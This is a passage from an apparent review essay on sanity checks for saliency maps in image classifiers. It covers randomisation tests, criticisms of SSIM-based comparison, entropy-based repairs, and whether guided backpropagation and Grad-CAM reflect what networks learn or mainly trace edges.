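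They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, they placed two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to classify the one that belonged to a particular group of five classes. Guided backpropagation marked both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. The ordinary gradient gave the same result, so both methods passed.

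This is good evidence that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. But it doesn't contradict Nie and colleagues, because Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, while Nie and colleagues compared different classes in the same network. Training on the pairs may have taught the convolutional layers to suppress baboons. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye, and their result is about which object the map marks, so within the espresso the map could still follow edges that had no effect on the network's answer.

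In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to how the test measures change. SSIM includes the covariance between the two maps, which is close to zero if either map is noise. A method that ignored the network and returned new random numbers each time would get a nearly perfect score. Since gradient maps are noisy, their good scores may come partly from the noise.

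Their second objection is that when only the top layers are randomised, strong activations in the intact lower layers will probably still dominate the output. Suppose two regions have the same number of activations, but those in one are ten times as strong. According to their theorem, if the strong region's contribution is positive, the weak region has only about a 3% chance of contributing more after random weights replace the layer above. Binder and colleagues randomised the upper part of VGG-16 and redrew the maps with another method, layer-wise relevance propagation. The maps still marked the outline of a fish and the contours of fingers, and still left out the lake and the grass. If the lower layers don't respond to the flat surface of a lake, no accurate map should mark it, whatever the upper layers do.

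I find this argument convincing for partly randomised networks. An outline that remains after randomisation may correctly show where the lower layers respond strongly, but it would then be evidence about those layers, not about the class. The argument does not explain the X-ray example, in which every layer was random, or Nie and colleagues' proof.

Binder and colleagues also report that guided backpropagation did better than gradient methods in a test on 1,000 photographs. They blurred the 30 patches that scored highest in each map and measured how far the network's output fell. This test may favour maps that follow edges, since blurring a flat patch hardly alters it. Running a plain edge detector through the same test would show how much of guided backpropagation's advantage comes from following edges.

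Another objection is that ignoring the signs of attribution values can change the result of the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues cite a note by Sundararajan and Taly showing that integrated gradients passes the test if the comparison keeps positive and negative values apart. Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the test only to check whether the map changes at all, not to rank methods that pass.

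### How researchers use the tests now

Hedström (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two repairs, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) presents them in more detail. One reduces the effect of noise by averaging over several samples. The other avoids comparing two maps directly. It measures the complexity of each map by its entropy, which is high when the values are spread widely, and calculates

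(entropy for the random network − entropy for the trained network) / entropy for the trained network

If the entropy is 4 for the trained network and 5 for the random one, the score is 0.25. *REPEAT* (2024) explains that maps of a random network should be mostly noise, while maps of a trained one should be more focused. An edge detector would score zero. But guided backpropagation might score well for the wrong reason, because it recovers the full picture from a random network and only part of it from a trained one. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) adopted this version of the test for satellite and aerial images.

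Researchers also still use the original test, often with reservations. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it to the last three layers of VGG-16 as a supplementary check and cites the published criticisms. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of findings by Binder and colleagues, who also advise against ignoring signs, as one of the paper's two replacements does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient, since an uninformative method can also pass.

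Whether a map appears to pass the randomisation test can also depend on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the maps built into a small transformer from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests a clear failure, but their top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Smooth maps with no negative values can have a high cosine similarity even when their peaks are in different places.

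*FedXCrop* (2026) tested attribution maps for a crop-disease classifier on 40 images. Randomising the classifier's final layer lowered the rank correlation with the original maps to 0.39 for Grad-CAM but only to 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to 0.32 or below only after earlier layers were randomised too. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test and that low-level image structure determines much of its map.

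New methods still produce attribution maps that look like edge maps. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) acknowledges this resemblance in its own maps, and therefore compares maps from a trained network and a fully random one on 100 photographs. Their average correlation was 0.28, and keeping only values above 0.5 gave an IoU of 0.04. This is good evidence that the method is not a fixed edge detector, but the trained network could still be causing it to highlight edges. Researchers would have to change those edges in the photographs to find out whether they affect the network's answer.

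### When brightness matters and the map shows an outline

*How do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?* (Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy, 2023) tests networks on a task that can't be solved from outlines alone. Each image shows a uniform grey disc among dozens of small squares, and the class depends only on the disc's brightness. Class 0, for example, includes brightness values of 0 to 30, 120 to 150 and 210 to 240, so a network can't solve the task by separating dark discs from light ones.

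A larger network classified 98.2% of test pictures correctly and a smaller one 91.7%, compared with a baseline of 35.3%. When networks were trained on pictures with rearranged pixels, which destroyed the disc's shape, the larger reached 97.6% and the smaller 84.5%. The larger network hardly needed the shape, while the smaller one evidently benefited from it.

Guided backpropagation tends to emphasise edges whether or not they matter, so Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy changed it to measure the effect of altering small patches instead of single pixels. They found the most common patterns of variation in patches from their pictures, then calculated how the output would change if they added a little of each pattern at each position. Like guided backpropagation, their method ignores negative connections. In many of the pictures, the new maps marked the disc's interior.

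This probably works because brightness is a property of an area. Changing one pixel inside the disc barely alters its average brightness and mainly adds a dot, while changing a whole patch alters the brightness directly. A researcher who saw only the usual map could wrongly conclude that the network recognises circles.

The study doesn't prove that the network uses the interior's brightness. The background is black before the program adds the squares, so the step in brightness at the disc's outline equals the disc's brightness. A network could therefore solve the task with edge filters that measure the size of the step. The patch maps are evidence against this, but the paper shows only selected examples. A direct test would be to change the interior's brightness while leaving a rim of the original grey. If the network's answer matched the rim's brightness, the outline map would be correct.

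### Sharp outlines and coarse regions

Grad-CAM usually shows a soft blob instead of an outline because it doesn't propagate gradients back through the early layers, where most of the simple edge filters are. Both kinds of map can mark background pixels. The gradient map of the eight-pixel row does so because the filter compares pixels on both sides of the edge, and Grad-CAM maps do so because deep units have large receptive fields and the program enlarges a coarse grid. A Grad-CAM map that extends past the object is therefore no evidence that the network is selective for edges. The deep units may also respond to pixels beyond the outline even when a gradient map follows it closely.

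Grad-CAM can also mark places unrelated to the object. It gives each unit the same weight at every position, so if a fur unit matters for the class "dog", the map also marks a fur rug on the other side of the room. The smoothness of Grad-CAM maps may also explain their poor SSIM scores, since two broad blobs can be similar even if they come from different networks.

Guided Grad-CAM shows the fine outlines from guided backpropagation only within the region that Grad-CAM selects. Guided backpropagation would have drawn much the same outlines for any class. If the map for "dog" shows a sharp contour of a dog's ear, the Grad-CAM part of the calculation is evidence that units near the ear supported the answer, but the contour itself shows mainly that the ear has an edge.
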